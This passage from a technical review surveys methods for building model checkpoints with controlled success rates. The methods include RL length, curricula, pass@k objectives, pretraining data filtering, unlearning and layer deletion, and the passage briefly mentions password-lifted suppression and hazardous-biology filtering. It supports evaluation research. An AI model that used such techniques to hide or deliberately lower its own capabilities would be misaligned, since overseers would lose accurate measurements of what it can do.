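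One of their experiments shows the effect of training length directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems of the same kind and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier ones. All figures are percentages.

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
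| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Checkpoints from early in the run therefore suit a designer who wants to vary pass@1 while keeping pass@256 roughly constant. The base model has the widest gap between the two numbers.

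Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples in the prompt, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This may explain part of their low pass@1, and some of the early gain from RL may come from learning to present an answer properly. A checkpoint that fails because it presents answers badly is a poor substitute for one that fails because the problem is hard.

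The base model's lead at large numbers of attempts is also small or absent in some comparisons. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in the same setting. On MATH500, all six RL-trained models were still ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, by one to six problems out of 500. On the 821 held-out problems, three of the six were level with it or slightly ahead. The clearest losses came with longer training.

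Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not teach it new ones. In one of their tests, a 30-problem competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

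Lucky guesses could inflate the competition results, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the models had 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

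They also tested whether temperature explained the crossover. They raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This slightly improved the RL-trained model's pass@k, but the base model's was still higher.

### A theory of the crossover

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. RLVR is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which means an automatic check determines the reward. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint from October 2026, and it analyses an idealised version of RL.

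The theory starts with a fixed stock of strategies that all tasks share. On each attempt, the language model picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves task x with probability q_xj. The success rate on the task is therefore

p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj.

RL changes only the probabilities w_j. It favours strategies with a high f_j, which is the strategy's average success over all tasks. After an amount of training τ, the new probability of strategy j is proportional to

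w_j · exp(τ f_j).

Strategies that work on many tasks become more likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, other strategies become less likely, and one of these may be the only strategy that works on certain tasks.

Suppose that only strategy A can solve 80% of the tasks and only strategy B can solve the other 20%. Each strategy works on 10% of the attempts that use it on its own tasks. The base model picks A on 60% of attempts and B on the rest, and RL raises A's share to 95%. The success rate per attempt then rises from 6% to 9.5% on A's tasks and falls from 4% to 0.5% on B's tasks.

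| Attempts per task | Base model solves | RL-trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 43.6% | 51.5% |
| 25 | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 87.9% |

With a hundred attempts, the base model already solves nearly all of A's tasks, so RL can add almost nothing there, but it loses more than half of B's tasks.

In general, the change in pass@k is

−k ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(k−1) G(p) dp,

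where G(p) is the share of tasks with a success rate of p or less after RL, minus the same share before RL. The formula follows from Dragoi and colleagues' weighted average of Cover@τ. In the example, G is 0.2 for rates between 0.5% and 4%, because RL has pushed B's tasks below these rates. It is −0.8 between 6% and 9.5%, because RL has lifted A's tasks above them. The gain on A's tasks therefore dominates at k = 1, and the loss on B's tasks dominates at large k, where the lowest rates carry almost all the weight.

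Liu also proves that the two pass@k curves cross at most as many times as G changes sign. In the example, G changes sign once and the curves cross once, at about 25 attempts.

The crossover is certain only under two assumptions. First, each strategy must be the only one that can solve some of the tasks, so making any strategy less likely lowers the success rate on those tasks. Second, the tasks on which the base model succeeds least often must depend entirely on strategies whose average success, f_j, is below the base model's pass@1. RL then makes those strategies less likely, so the lowest success rate in the set falls, and for large enough k this loss outweighs every gain.

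Without the second assumption, the crossover can disappear. Suppose strategy A also solves B's tasks 9% of the time. The same shift towards A now lowers the success rate on B's tasks only from 9.4% to 9.05%, while the rate on A's tasks still rises from 6% to 9.5%. The lowest rate therefore rises from 6% to 9.05%, and the RL-trained model does better at every k. The loss also disappears if one strategy is the best on every task, or if each task has its own strategies and training on one task cannot affect another.

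The theory's weakest assumption is that the q_xj never change. If training teaches a model a new strategy, or makes it carry out an old one more reliably, the theorem no longer applies. Liu's conclusion that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore depends on assuming that RL only reweights strategies the model already has, which is what Yue and colleagues and their critics disagree about.

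The preprint also contradicts itself in two places. Its appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every task, although the first assumption requires tasks that only one strategy can solve. For simulations in which the hardest tasks keep a good backup strategy, the main text reports no crossovers in 400 cases, but the appendix reports them in 15% of cases.

Liu trained no language models but compared the theory with published results from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.9 points above its base model with one attempt, 3.0 points above with 64 and 0.8 points below with 256, which is consistent with a single crossover. On MATH500 there was no crossover within 256 attempts. This is also consistent, because the theory doesn't predict how many attempts a crossover requires. Results at only a few numbers of attempts can't establish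 whether the mechanism is right.

### When the trained model stays ahead

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that RL leaves the base model ahead when both models get many attempts. In their summary of *ProRL*, they argue that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead. In Yue and colleagues' table, however, the longest run lost the most at 256 attempts, so training length alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. The choice of training tasks may also matter, particularly whether they are at the edge of what the model can do.

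In the more recent *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to write formal specifications, which are precise, computer-checkable statements of what a program must do. They used SFT on 19,500 examples, followed by RL. On 300 test problems, pass@4 rose from 0.7% to 82.7% for the smaller model and from 14.3% to 84.3% for the larger one.

For the smaller model, these figures rule out an early crossover. The base model's pass@4 is 0.7%, and 256 attempts make 64 groups of four, so its pass@256 is at most 1 − (1 − 0.007)^64, or about 36%. It would reach that limit only if every problem were equally hard. By the same reasoning, the base model would need at least about 1,000 attempts to match the trained model's pass@4. These limits are rough because 0.7% is only about two of the 300 problems. For the larger model, the same calculation rules out almost nothing.

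This does not show that RL alone produced the new ability. More capable models generated much of the SFT data, and Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can raise the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Wang and colleagues report that, for both models, RL raised pass@4 above the level reached with SFT alone, but four attempts are too few to show what happens at large k.

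Li and colleagues trained the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on office tasks. It already succeeded in about half of its attempts before RL, and training gave it almost no advantage at 20 attempts. A crossover, or something close to one, seems more likely when the starting model can already solve most of the tasks occasionally. When the starting model almost never succeeds, training can improve the success rate more at every k.

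### Choosing a checkpoint and measuring it again

Neither the peak in pass@k nor the crossover comes at a predictable point, so a designer has to measure checkpoints to find the right one. Saving most often near the start helps, because variety can disappear within the first few epochs. In Dang and colleagues' SFT runs, one epoch was 171 steps, so a designer who saved only at the end of each epoch could miss much of the useful range. Saving at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on covers that range with few files.

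The designer should measure every candidate on held-out tasks, because scores on the training problems can greatly overstate how much later checkpoints have improved. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450, but by only 3 on the held-out problems.

Individual checkpoints are also noisy. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied this noise during pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. Each update depends partly on which data happen to come up, so a checkpoint can be unusually good or bad for its stage, and random sampling adds noise to its score. They averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints before each test and measured how consistently scores rose over the run, on a scale where 1 means every checkpoint scores higher than the one before. Averaging four checkpoints raised this figure from 0.24 to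 0.75 on a reading comprehension test but lowered it slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20, on a broad test of knowledge.

Averaging checkpoints' weights produces a new model, so its score doesn't describe any of the checkpoints that went into it. A designer who prefers the steadier result can use the averaged model as the capability checkpoint.

For rarely solved tasks, pass@k is a noisier measure than pass@1, although *MaP* recommends it as the less noisy of the two. By the paper's approximation, the variance of a pass@k estimate is k²(1 − p)^(2(k−1)) times that of a pass@1 estimate from the same number of attempts. At p = 0.05 and k = 16, this factor is about 55, which makes the standard error more than seven times as large in percentage points. A designer can compare many candidates on pass@1 with a modest number of attempts, but needs far more to compare them on pass@k.

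For the skewed checkpoint described earlier, 16 attempts at each of 500 tasks would estimate pass@1 on those tasks with a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points. The designer can then use Kazdan and colleagues' method to roughly predict pass@100, and keep the few candidates that come close to both targets.

It also helps to repeat the training with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and other chance details. Someone who only needs one checkpoint can pick the best from any run, but a claim that a method, such as stopping after 150 steps, produces a particular profile needs evidence that other runs give similar numbers at the same step.

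The selected checkpoint then needs new measurements, because selection favours lucky scores. If 20 checkpoints all have a true pass@100 of 70%, and each is measured with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest score will be about 73.7% on average. Choosing the score closest to a target has a similar effect, since some checkpoints score near the target by chance.

A fresh set of attempts at the same tasks removes this bias for those tasks if the designer reports the new result and discards the old one. If the new result misses the target and the designer moves on to the next candidate, the selection starts again, and the checkpoint that finally passes needs another fresh set of attempts. To make a claim about tasks of that kind in general, the designer also needs to test the checkpoint on tasks that weren't used in the selection, since it may have scored well only because the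 original tasks happened to suit it.

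## Training data, curriculum and objective

Stopping a run early or averaging its checkpoints is limited by what the model learned from its training data. A designer who also controls the data can influence which tasks the model solves reliably, occasionally or never.

This is hard to plan with an ordinary base model, because its training text is so large that nobody knows exactly which skills it covers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on program-generated arithmetic puzzles, so they knew every skill the models had practised and how often.

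### Training from scratch on arithmetic puzzles

In a puzzle of this kind, one school might have 3 teachers and a second school 5 more than the first, and the task is to find the total number of teachers. Solving it takes two operations. Puzzles with more operations are harder, and the program can present the same calculation as a story about schools, zoo animals or film festivals.

The models had 100 million weights and trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of puzzles with 2–10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied RL with about 200,000 puzzles from one of four ranges: 7–10 operations (8–10 in the paper's appendix), 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20. They tested the resulting models with up to 128 attempts per puzzle.

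| Operations in the test puzzle | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Near 100% | Pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not, whichever range RL used |
| 11–14 | Above zero | Pass@128 rose after RL on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Near zero | Pass@128 rose after RL on 11–14, although no training puzzle was this long |

The largest gain in pass@128 on the longer puzzles, 42 points, came from RL at the edge of competence, meaning tasks that a model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves in many. When RL used puzzles with 7–10 or 17–20 operations, the model's rewards soon stopped rising.

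This is probably because RL learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. The model made six attempts at each puzzle, so with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^6 − (1 − p)^6.

This is 0.6% at p = 0.1%, 26% at p = 5%, 97% at p = 50% and 6% at p = 99%. The model therefore learns almost nothing from puzzles that are far too hard or far too easy, though they still use compute.

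The edge moves as the model improves, so the order of training matters too. A model that has learned puzzles with 11–14 operations may start solving longer ones occasionally, and RL can then train on those. Zhang and colleagues recommend periodically re-testing the pool of tasks and reselecting the training tasks.

Based on their results, they think some researchers find that RL only redistributes success because those researchers tested on mathematics and programming, which pre-training already covers well. But the base model might solve some of the longer puzzles in 100,000 attempts.

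### How much early exposure a skill needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a new setting a model must see before RL can build on it. They pre-trained models on zoo puzzles with 2–20 operations and added a small share of two-operation school puzzles. RL then used equal shares of zoo and school puzzles, with up to 20 operations.

When school puzzles made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to teach the model the longer ones. At 1%, the model learned to solve school puzzles with up to 20 operations. Pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

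The 1% threshold may not apply generally. In another experiment, school puzzles made up 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range of 2–20 operations, and the models did well on them even when RL contained none. The content of the early examples therefore matters as well as their number. Also, 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than a handful of examples.

A designer can also adjust the RL data. When RL started from a model that had seen 1% of two-operation school puzzles, using 0% or 1% school puzzles in RL barely improved performance on them. Raising the share to 10% increased pass@128 on school puzzles by more than 76 points, while performance on zoo puzzles stayed stable. Larger shares added little, so a designer who wants occasional success would try shares between 1% and 10%.

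Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the longest puzzles were in the pre-training data. With more of them, the model performed better both before and after RL, but RL improved it less. RL helped most when these puzzles made up about 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on puzzles with 15–20 operations by more than 22 points.

### Mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and RL. Zhang and colleagues kept the pre-training objective, next-token prediction, but narrowed the data: 80% of the puzzles had 11–14 operations, and the rest had 2–10 so that the model wouldn't forget them. They then divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL on the same mix of puzzles. By their accounting, one RL puzzle with its six attempts uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

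On puzzles with 15–20 operations, mid-training followed by RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8%. Using 80% of the training budget for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on puzzles with 11–14 operations, while using 80% for RL gave the highest pass@1 on those with 15–20.

The advantage of mid-training was less consistent for pass@128. At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on puzzles with 15–20 operations, while the mix with 80% RL still had the highest pass@1. A designer could use this difference to make checkpoints whose ranking changes with the number of attempts.

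Mid-training also changes what counts as new to the model. After mid-training on 11–14 operations, a test of untrained combinations has to start at 15 operations.

### Why each step needs checking at 128 attempts

The answers to these puzzles are often small whole numbers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model must work out how many high schools a city has, and the answer is 2. A model that guesses the right number once in 100 attempts, on average, would reach a pass@128 of 72%.

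Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the final answer and every required step were right. A program split the model's solution into steps and compared them with the known calculation. Each quantity had to appear, depend on the right earlier quantities and have the right value. Extra steps didn't count against the model.

This rule nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but it also rejects valid solutions that skip one of the expected quantities. The score therefore measures success by the expected method.

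The same check can be part of the RL reward. If RL rewards only the final answer, it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that including the steps in the reward raised pass@1 by 4–5% on puzzles with 15–20 operations. One mix that worked well gave 20% of the weight to the answer and 80% to the steps.

### A recipe for occasional success

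These experiments suggest a way to build a capability checkpoint from scratch:

1. Generate tasks that combine a few component skills, and count the steps each task needs.
2. Train the model on the components and on short combinations. Keep longer combinations out of every training stage, and remove duplicates between the training and test sets.
3. Test each component separately by giving the model the intermediate results and asking for one step.
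4. Measure success at each length just beyond the trained range, checking every step. Look for lengths at which pass@1 is low and pass@128 is high.
5. If success is too rare, include some slightly longer combinations in training and keep the test lengths out. If it is too common, remove the longest training examples or test on longer tasks.

The third step is necessary because a model can have every skill a long task requires and still fail because it cannot combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes such models from those that lack a component skill. Qu tested three small language models on synthetic tasks. Some checkpoints performed every component reliably but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, they sometimes succeeded, and RL then improved them substantially.

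The fourth step requires measurement because success on longer tasks can't be predicted from success on shorter ones. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate per operation and has a pass@128 of 99% on ten-operation puzzles. It must then get each operation right at least 71.6% of the time, so its pass@128 should be at least 57% at 15 operations and 15% at 20. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved almost none of the puzzles in that range. Its success fell much faster beyond the trained lengths than a constant error rate would explain.

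This method gives a designer unusually good control, but the resulting model can do only one kind of puzzle. It would be a poor test of elicitation by prompting, for example, because it never learned to follow instructions. Starting from a general-purpose model solves that problem, but then the designer doesn't know what pre-training covered.

Part of the recipe can still carry over to agents that use tools. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed GRADUS, a method that turns the rules of a system, such as an airline's booking software, into training tasks. It starts with single actions, such as cancelling a booking, then builds longer tasks in which one action changes what the rules allow next. They used the simpler tasks mainly for SFT and the more complex ones mainly for RL. Someone building a capability checkpoint could instead leave the most complex tasks out of training and test the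 model on them.

Ping and colleagues also point out that developers often generate such data by having a model propose tasks and keeping only those it solves immediately, which removes many of the hard ones. GRADUS revises failed tasks and looks for better solutions before discarding them. With the same model proposing tasks and the same amount of data, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 76% in one attempt, compared with 59% for the best alternative they built. Their main results give single-attempt success averaged over five runs, so they don't show how the harder data affected pass@k.

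### Re-measuring tasks chosen after a failure

Zhang and colleagues advise choosing RL tasks that the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. This works well for choosing training data, but some tasks meet this criterion by chance, so the designer has to remeasure the model's success rates on the selected tasks with fresh attempts.

Suppose a designer tests the skewed checkpoint described earlier and keeps only the tasks it failed on the first attempt but solved at least once in the next ten. On those attempts, pass@1 appears to be 0% and pass@10 appears to be 100%. On new attempts at the same tasks, pass@1 would be about 10% and pass@10 about 55%.

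The even checkpoint has a 5% success rate on every task, so the 38% of tasks that would meet the rule differ from the rest only by luck.

The same mistake can make useless training look effective. If a designer selects tasks that the skewed checkpoint first failed and later solved, its original score on them is 0% because of how they were selected. The score after training will be about 10% even if training changed nothing. A fair comparison uses fresh attempts from both the old and new checkpoints.

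### Rewarding a group of attempts for one success

A designer can also keep the tasks the same and change what RL rewards. Ordinary RL scores each attempt separately. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a group of k attempts if at least one of them succeeded. The model still makes each attempt without seeing the others.

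Their simplest version divided the attempts at a task into separate groups. A more efficient version considers every possible group of k among N attempts. If N_neg of the attempts failed, the average group reward is

1 − C(N_neg, k) / C(N, k).

This is the same formula as the unbiased estimator of pass@k. The method then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt, based on the groups that contain it.

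Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and k = 4. If one attempt succeeds, half of the possible groups of four contain it, so the average group reward is 0.5 and the successful attempt gets a weight of +1.0. If four attempts succeed, 69 of the 70 possible groups contain a success, and each successful attempt gets a weight of only +0.12. Ordinary RL gives weights of +2.6 and +1.0 in these two cases. The new objective therefore puts much more of its emphasis on tasks that the model rarely solves.

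Once five of the eight attempts succeed, every group of four contains a success, and the task no longer affects training. Ordinary RL would keep raising the success rate until all eight attempts succeeded. This difference helps a designer who wants to raise pass@k without making the model fully reliable.

Maximising pass@k directly would multiply each task's ordinary training signal by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) explain in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 for a task with p = 5% and 0.06 for one with p = 50%. This weighting can't help with a task that the model never solves during training, because there is no signal to multiply.

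Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show that, as the number of attempts grows, Chen and colleagues' method maximises (2/k) · arcsin(√pass@k) for each task rather than pass@k itself. This gives extra weight to tasks whose pass@k is close to 0 or 1. A designer still has to measure the resulting average pass@k.

Chen and colleagues compared the objectives on Seed1.5-VL-Small, an internal ByteDance model that handles images and text, and on two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The Seed results are averages over two benchmarks, and the Qwen results come from a collection of logic and number puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1 / pass@k in percent.

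| Model and tasks | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Pass@k training | Pass@k training, then ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all puzzles | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all puzzles | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "Crypto" puzzles | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 5.7 | 14.0 / 39.7 | 96.9 / 98.3 |

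On the Seed model and the larger Qwen model, pass@k training gave a slightly higher pass@k and a slightly lower pass@1 than ordinary RL. The differences are about a point, so changing the objective alone would not produce a large gap between pass@k and pass@1.

On the smaller Qwen model, pass@k training raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Chen and colleagues think that the model had settled too early on a narrow set of approaches under ordinary RL, and that pass@k training kept it trying different ones. After pass@k training on the Crypto puzzles, the checkpoint had a pass@1 of 14.0% and a pass@k of 39.7%, a gap that a designer might want. Ordinary RL then raised its pass@1 to 96.9%, though some of that improvement may come from the additional training rather than the order of the two objectives.

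In the simplest version of the method, failed attempts also receive a reward when another attempt in their group succeeds. To test whether this explained the gains, Chen and colleagues rewarded 10–50% of failed attempts at random in ordinary RL. Performance got worse, so rewarding failures does not help by itself.

### Training on records of repeated attempts

Researchers can also train a model on whole sequences of failures that end in success. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICPRL* with models that solve physics puzzles from images. In one set of puzzles, PHYRE, the model places a ball in a scene so that the resulting collisions make a green ball touch a target. It has up to ten attempts, and after each failure it receives a record of what it has tried.

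Xu and colleagues used SFT to train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One learned from stronger models' records, which often contained 5–10 attempts before the solution, and the other learned only from solutions that worked the first time. The table gives the share of PHYRE puzzles solved within each number of attempts.

| Training data | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 7 attempts | 10 attempts |
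|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt successes | 13.2% | 21.6% | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| Records of repeated attempts | 3.7% | 27.3% | 34.2% | 36.1% |

The model trained on repeated attempts scored much lower on the first attempt but was ahead by the fourth. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern but took the lead only at the seventh attempt.

The later attempts depend on the earlier ones, so these figures are not pass@k results. With a pass@1 of 3.7%, four independent attempts could solve at most 14% of the puzzles, even if every puzzle were equally likely to be solved. The model solved 27%, so it must have used the record of its failures. It may have learned something about the physics of each scene, or simply avoided repeating moves that had failed.

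The source of the examples may explain part of the difference. Both training sets had the same number of examples, but the repeated attempts came from stronger models and the first-attempt successes came from a systematic search through possible moves. The results for a third version, trained with RL, also appear to contain an error. Its share of solved puzzles falls from 41.8% within seven attempts to 40.0% within ten, but a cumulative share cannot fall.

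To measure pass@k for these models, an evaluator would have to clear the record of earlier attempts before each new one. The model trained on repeated attempts might then lose its lead, since it would have no earlier failures to learn from.

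## Removing data or parts of the network

Another way to lower a model's success rate is ablation, or removing something. The term covers both leaving data out of training and changing a trained model by deleting part of it, disturbing its weights, or training it to stop using some of its knowledge. Models made in these two ways can have the same pass@1 but differ in how likely they are to succeed at least once in many attempts, and in how easily further training restores the capability.

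### Uniform and selective loss

Suppose a model has p = 50% on each of 100 tasks, and three different removals each bring its pass@1 down to 10%.

| Type of loss | Success rates after removal | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% on all 100 tasks | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Selective | 0% on 80 tasks, 50% on 20 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Selective but incomplete | 1% on 80 tasks, 46% on 20 | 10% | 28% | 71% |

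Pass@k stays high when removal weakens the model evenly across tasks, but if removal eliminates success on some tasks, pass@k can't exceed the share of tasks the model can still solve. If the model keeps a small chance of success on the affected tasks, pass@k is similar to that of complete removal at ten attempts but very different at a hundred. A designer who wants rare success therefore needs a removal that lowers p, the chance of success per attempt, but keeps it above zero, while a control model that fails however often it tries needs p to be zero.

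### Leaving data out of pre-training

Zhang and colleagues could withhold school puzzles from their small models because a program had written all the training data. With ordinary web text, researchers first have to find the relevant documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for specialised biology that could be relevant to biological threats. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

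Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers, and flagged documents containing at least two of them. In the second, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to remove. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which took out 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

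O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. When the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, about chance. When the models could see all four options, the scores were 43.0% and 35.4%. The filtered model may have scored above chance because it kept some knowledge or because it used clues in the options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, but O'Brien and colleagues had removed many of the easily guessed questions from their version.

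The side effects were small. The strongly filtered model scored 43.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 44.9% without filtering. Using the classifier in the final stage raised the score to 44.8%.

Changing the filter strength had little effect on how far scores fell. Models trained with four combinations of strong and weak filtering averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on the two biology tests, against 39.7% for the unfiltered model. A designer who wants a score in between could try returning a known share of the removed documents to the training data.

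In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to exclude medical knowledge by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document about something else may contain a few medical sentences. They varied the threshold of the classifier that labelled the tokens to remove between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed biology knowledge less than removing documents did.

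The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. A threshold chosen on a small model will therefore probably remove too much from a larger one. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and no noticeable loss in other subjects.

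None of these scores is a pass@k, so they don't show whether p reached zero. Whether it did probably depends on the task. If a task requires a specific fact that appears only in the removed text, the model can only guess, so p will be close to zero when the answer is long and exact, but about 25% on a four-option question. If the model can work out the answer from the biology it did learn, p may fall without reaching zero.

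A filtered model can also use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The same checkpoint could therefore have a p near zero without a search tool and a high p with one.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it stops producing certain knowledge but keeps the rest. One method, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the material to forget while lowering it on the material to keep. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the network's internal activity towards a random direction when it processes the unwanted material. The strength of the unlearning depends on the balance between forgetting and keeping, and on the amount of training. Unlearning is meant to work for every prompt, unlike suppression that a password can lift.

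Measurements over many attempts do exist here. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors and then had to forget the facts about 20 of those authors. They sampled 200 answers to each question, and an automatic judge checked whether each answer contained the fact. Scored this way, their measure, leak@k, is the same as pass@k, with a leaked fact counted as a success.

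| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

LoUK succeeded 5% of the time in one attempt and 60% in 128, but a model that had never seen the authors reached 62% in 128. Most of LoUK's later successes could therefore be guesses, or wrong answers that the judge accepted. Without the second model as a control, a designer who wants this profile could easily mistake them for remaining knowledge.

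In one attempt, the LoUK model gave the right answer less often than the control model, which had never learned it, so unlearning probably taught the LoUK model to avoid the right answers. RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, goes further by repeatedly sampling the model's answers and also training against those that still contain the facts.

Even the RULE-GradDiff results do not show that p is zero. With a pass@1 of about 0.1%, pass@128 could reach at most about 12%, and only if every question had the same chance of success. The pass@128 of 4.1% is therefore compatible with many questions that the model answers correctly once in several thousand attempts. For the other methods, pass@k kept rising with k, which fits a lowered p better than a hard cap.

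How much extra attempts reveal depends on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied top-p, which restricts each choice to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a set level. At a top-p of 0.2, extra attempts revealed little, even at a high temperature, but at 1.0 they revealed much more. An evaluator who always takes the most likely word could therefore conclude that facts have been removed from the model when it would still produce them in ordinary use.

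Unlearning can also break more than intended. After unlearning with NPO, a different model produced gibberish when it had to write its own answers to the biology questions. When the options included "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90% of the time. Its multiple-choice score stayed at 26% regardless of the number of attempts, but it is a poor example of a model that lacks a particular piece of knowledge because it can no longer answer questions properly.

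### Deleting layers, adding noise and rounding weights

The remaining methods damage the network without targeting a particular subject. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a researcher can delete some of them. The damage depends on how many layers are deleted and which ones. One common method estimates how much each layer contributes and deletes those that contribute least.

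Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. The model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell only gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Testing only general knowledge could therefore leave most of the damage undetected.

Solution length may explain part of the difference. Suppose damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. Success then falls from 90% to 74% on a ten-step task and from 37% to 5% on a hundred-step task. This damage still wouldn't cap pass@k, since a hundred independent attempts at the longer task would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

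Wang and colleagues gave models with layers removed up to 32 attempts at each AIME24 problem. More attempts helped, but models missing two or more layers still scored far below the intact model. They often repeated the same doubts or deductions until they reached the length limit, and their attempts became less varied. Changing the temperature did not fix this. These results suggest that the loss is partly selective, although 32 attempts can't distinguish a per-attempt success rate of zero from one of 0.5%, which gives only a 15% chance of at least one success.

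Deleting attention heads would allow smaller cuts to the network than deleting whole layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text, and a layer usually has dozens of them. Wang and colleagues deleted only whole layers, so their pass@k results may not hold for heads.

Noise gives a continuous dose. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, changed every weight w to

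(1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original weight to replace. At α = 0.25 and β = 0, the method only shrinks the weights, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.45. At α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the original model is left. Because noise reaches the whole network, it should lower p on many tasks at once, but Lee and colleagues always repaired the model with further training. Their results don't give pass@1 or pass@k for noise alone.

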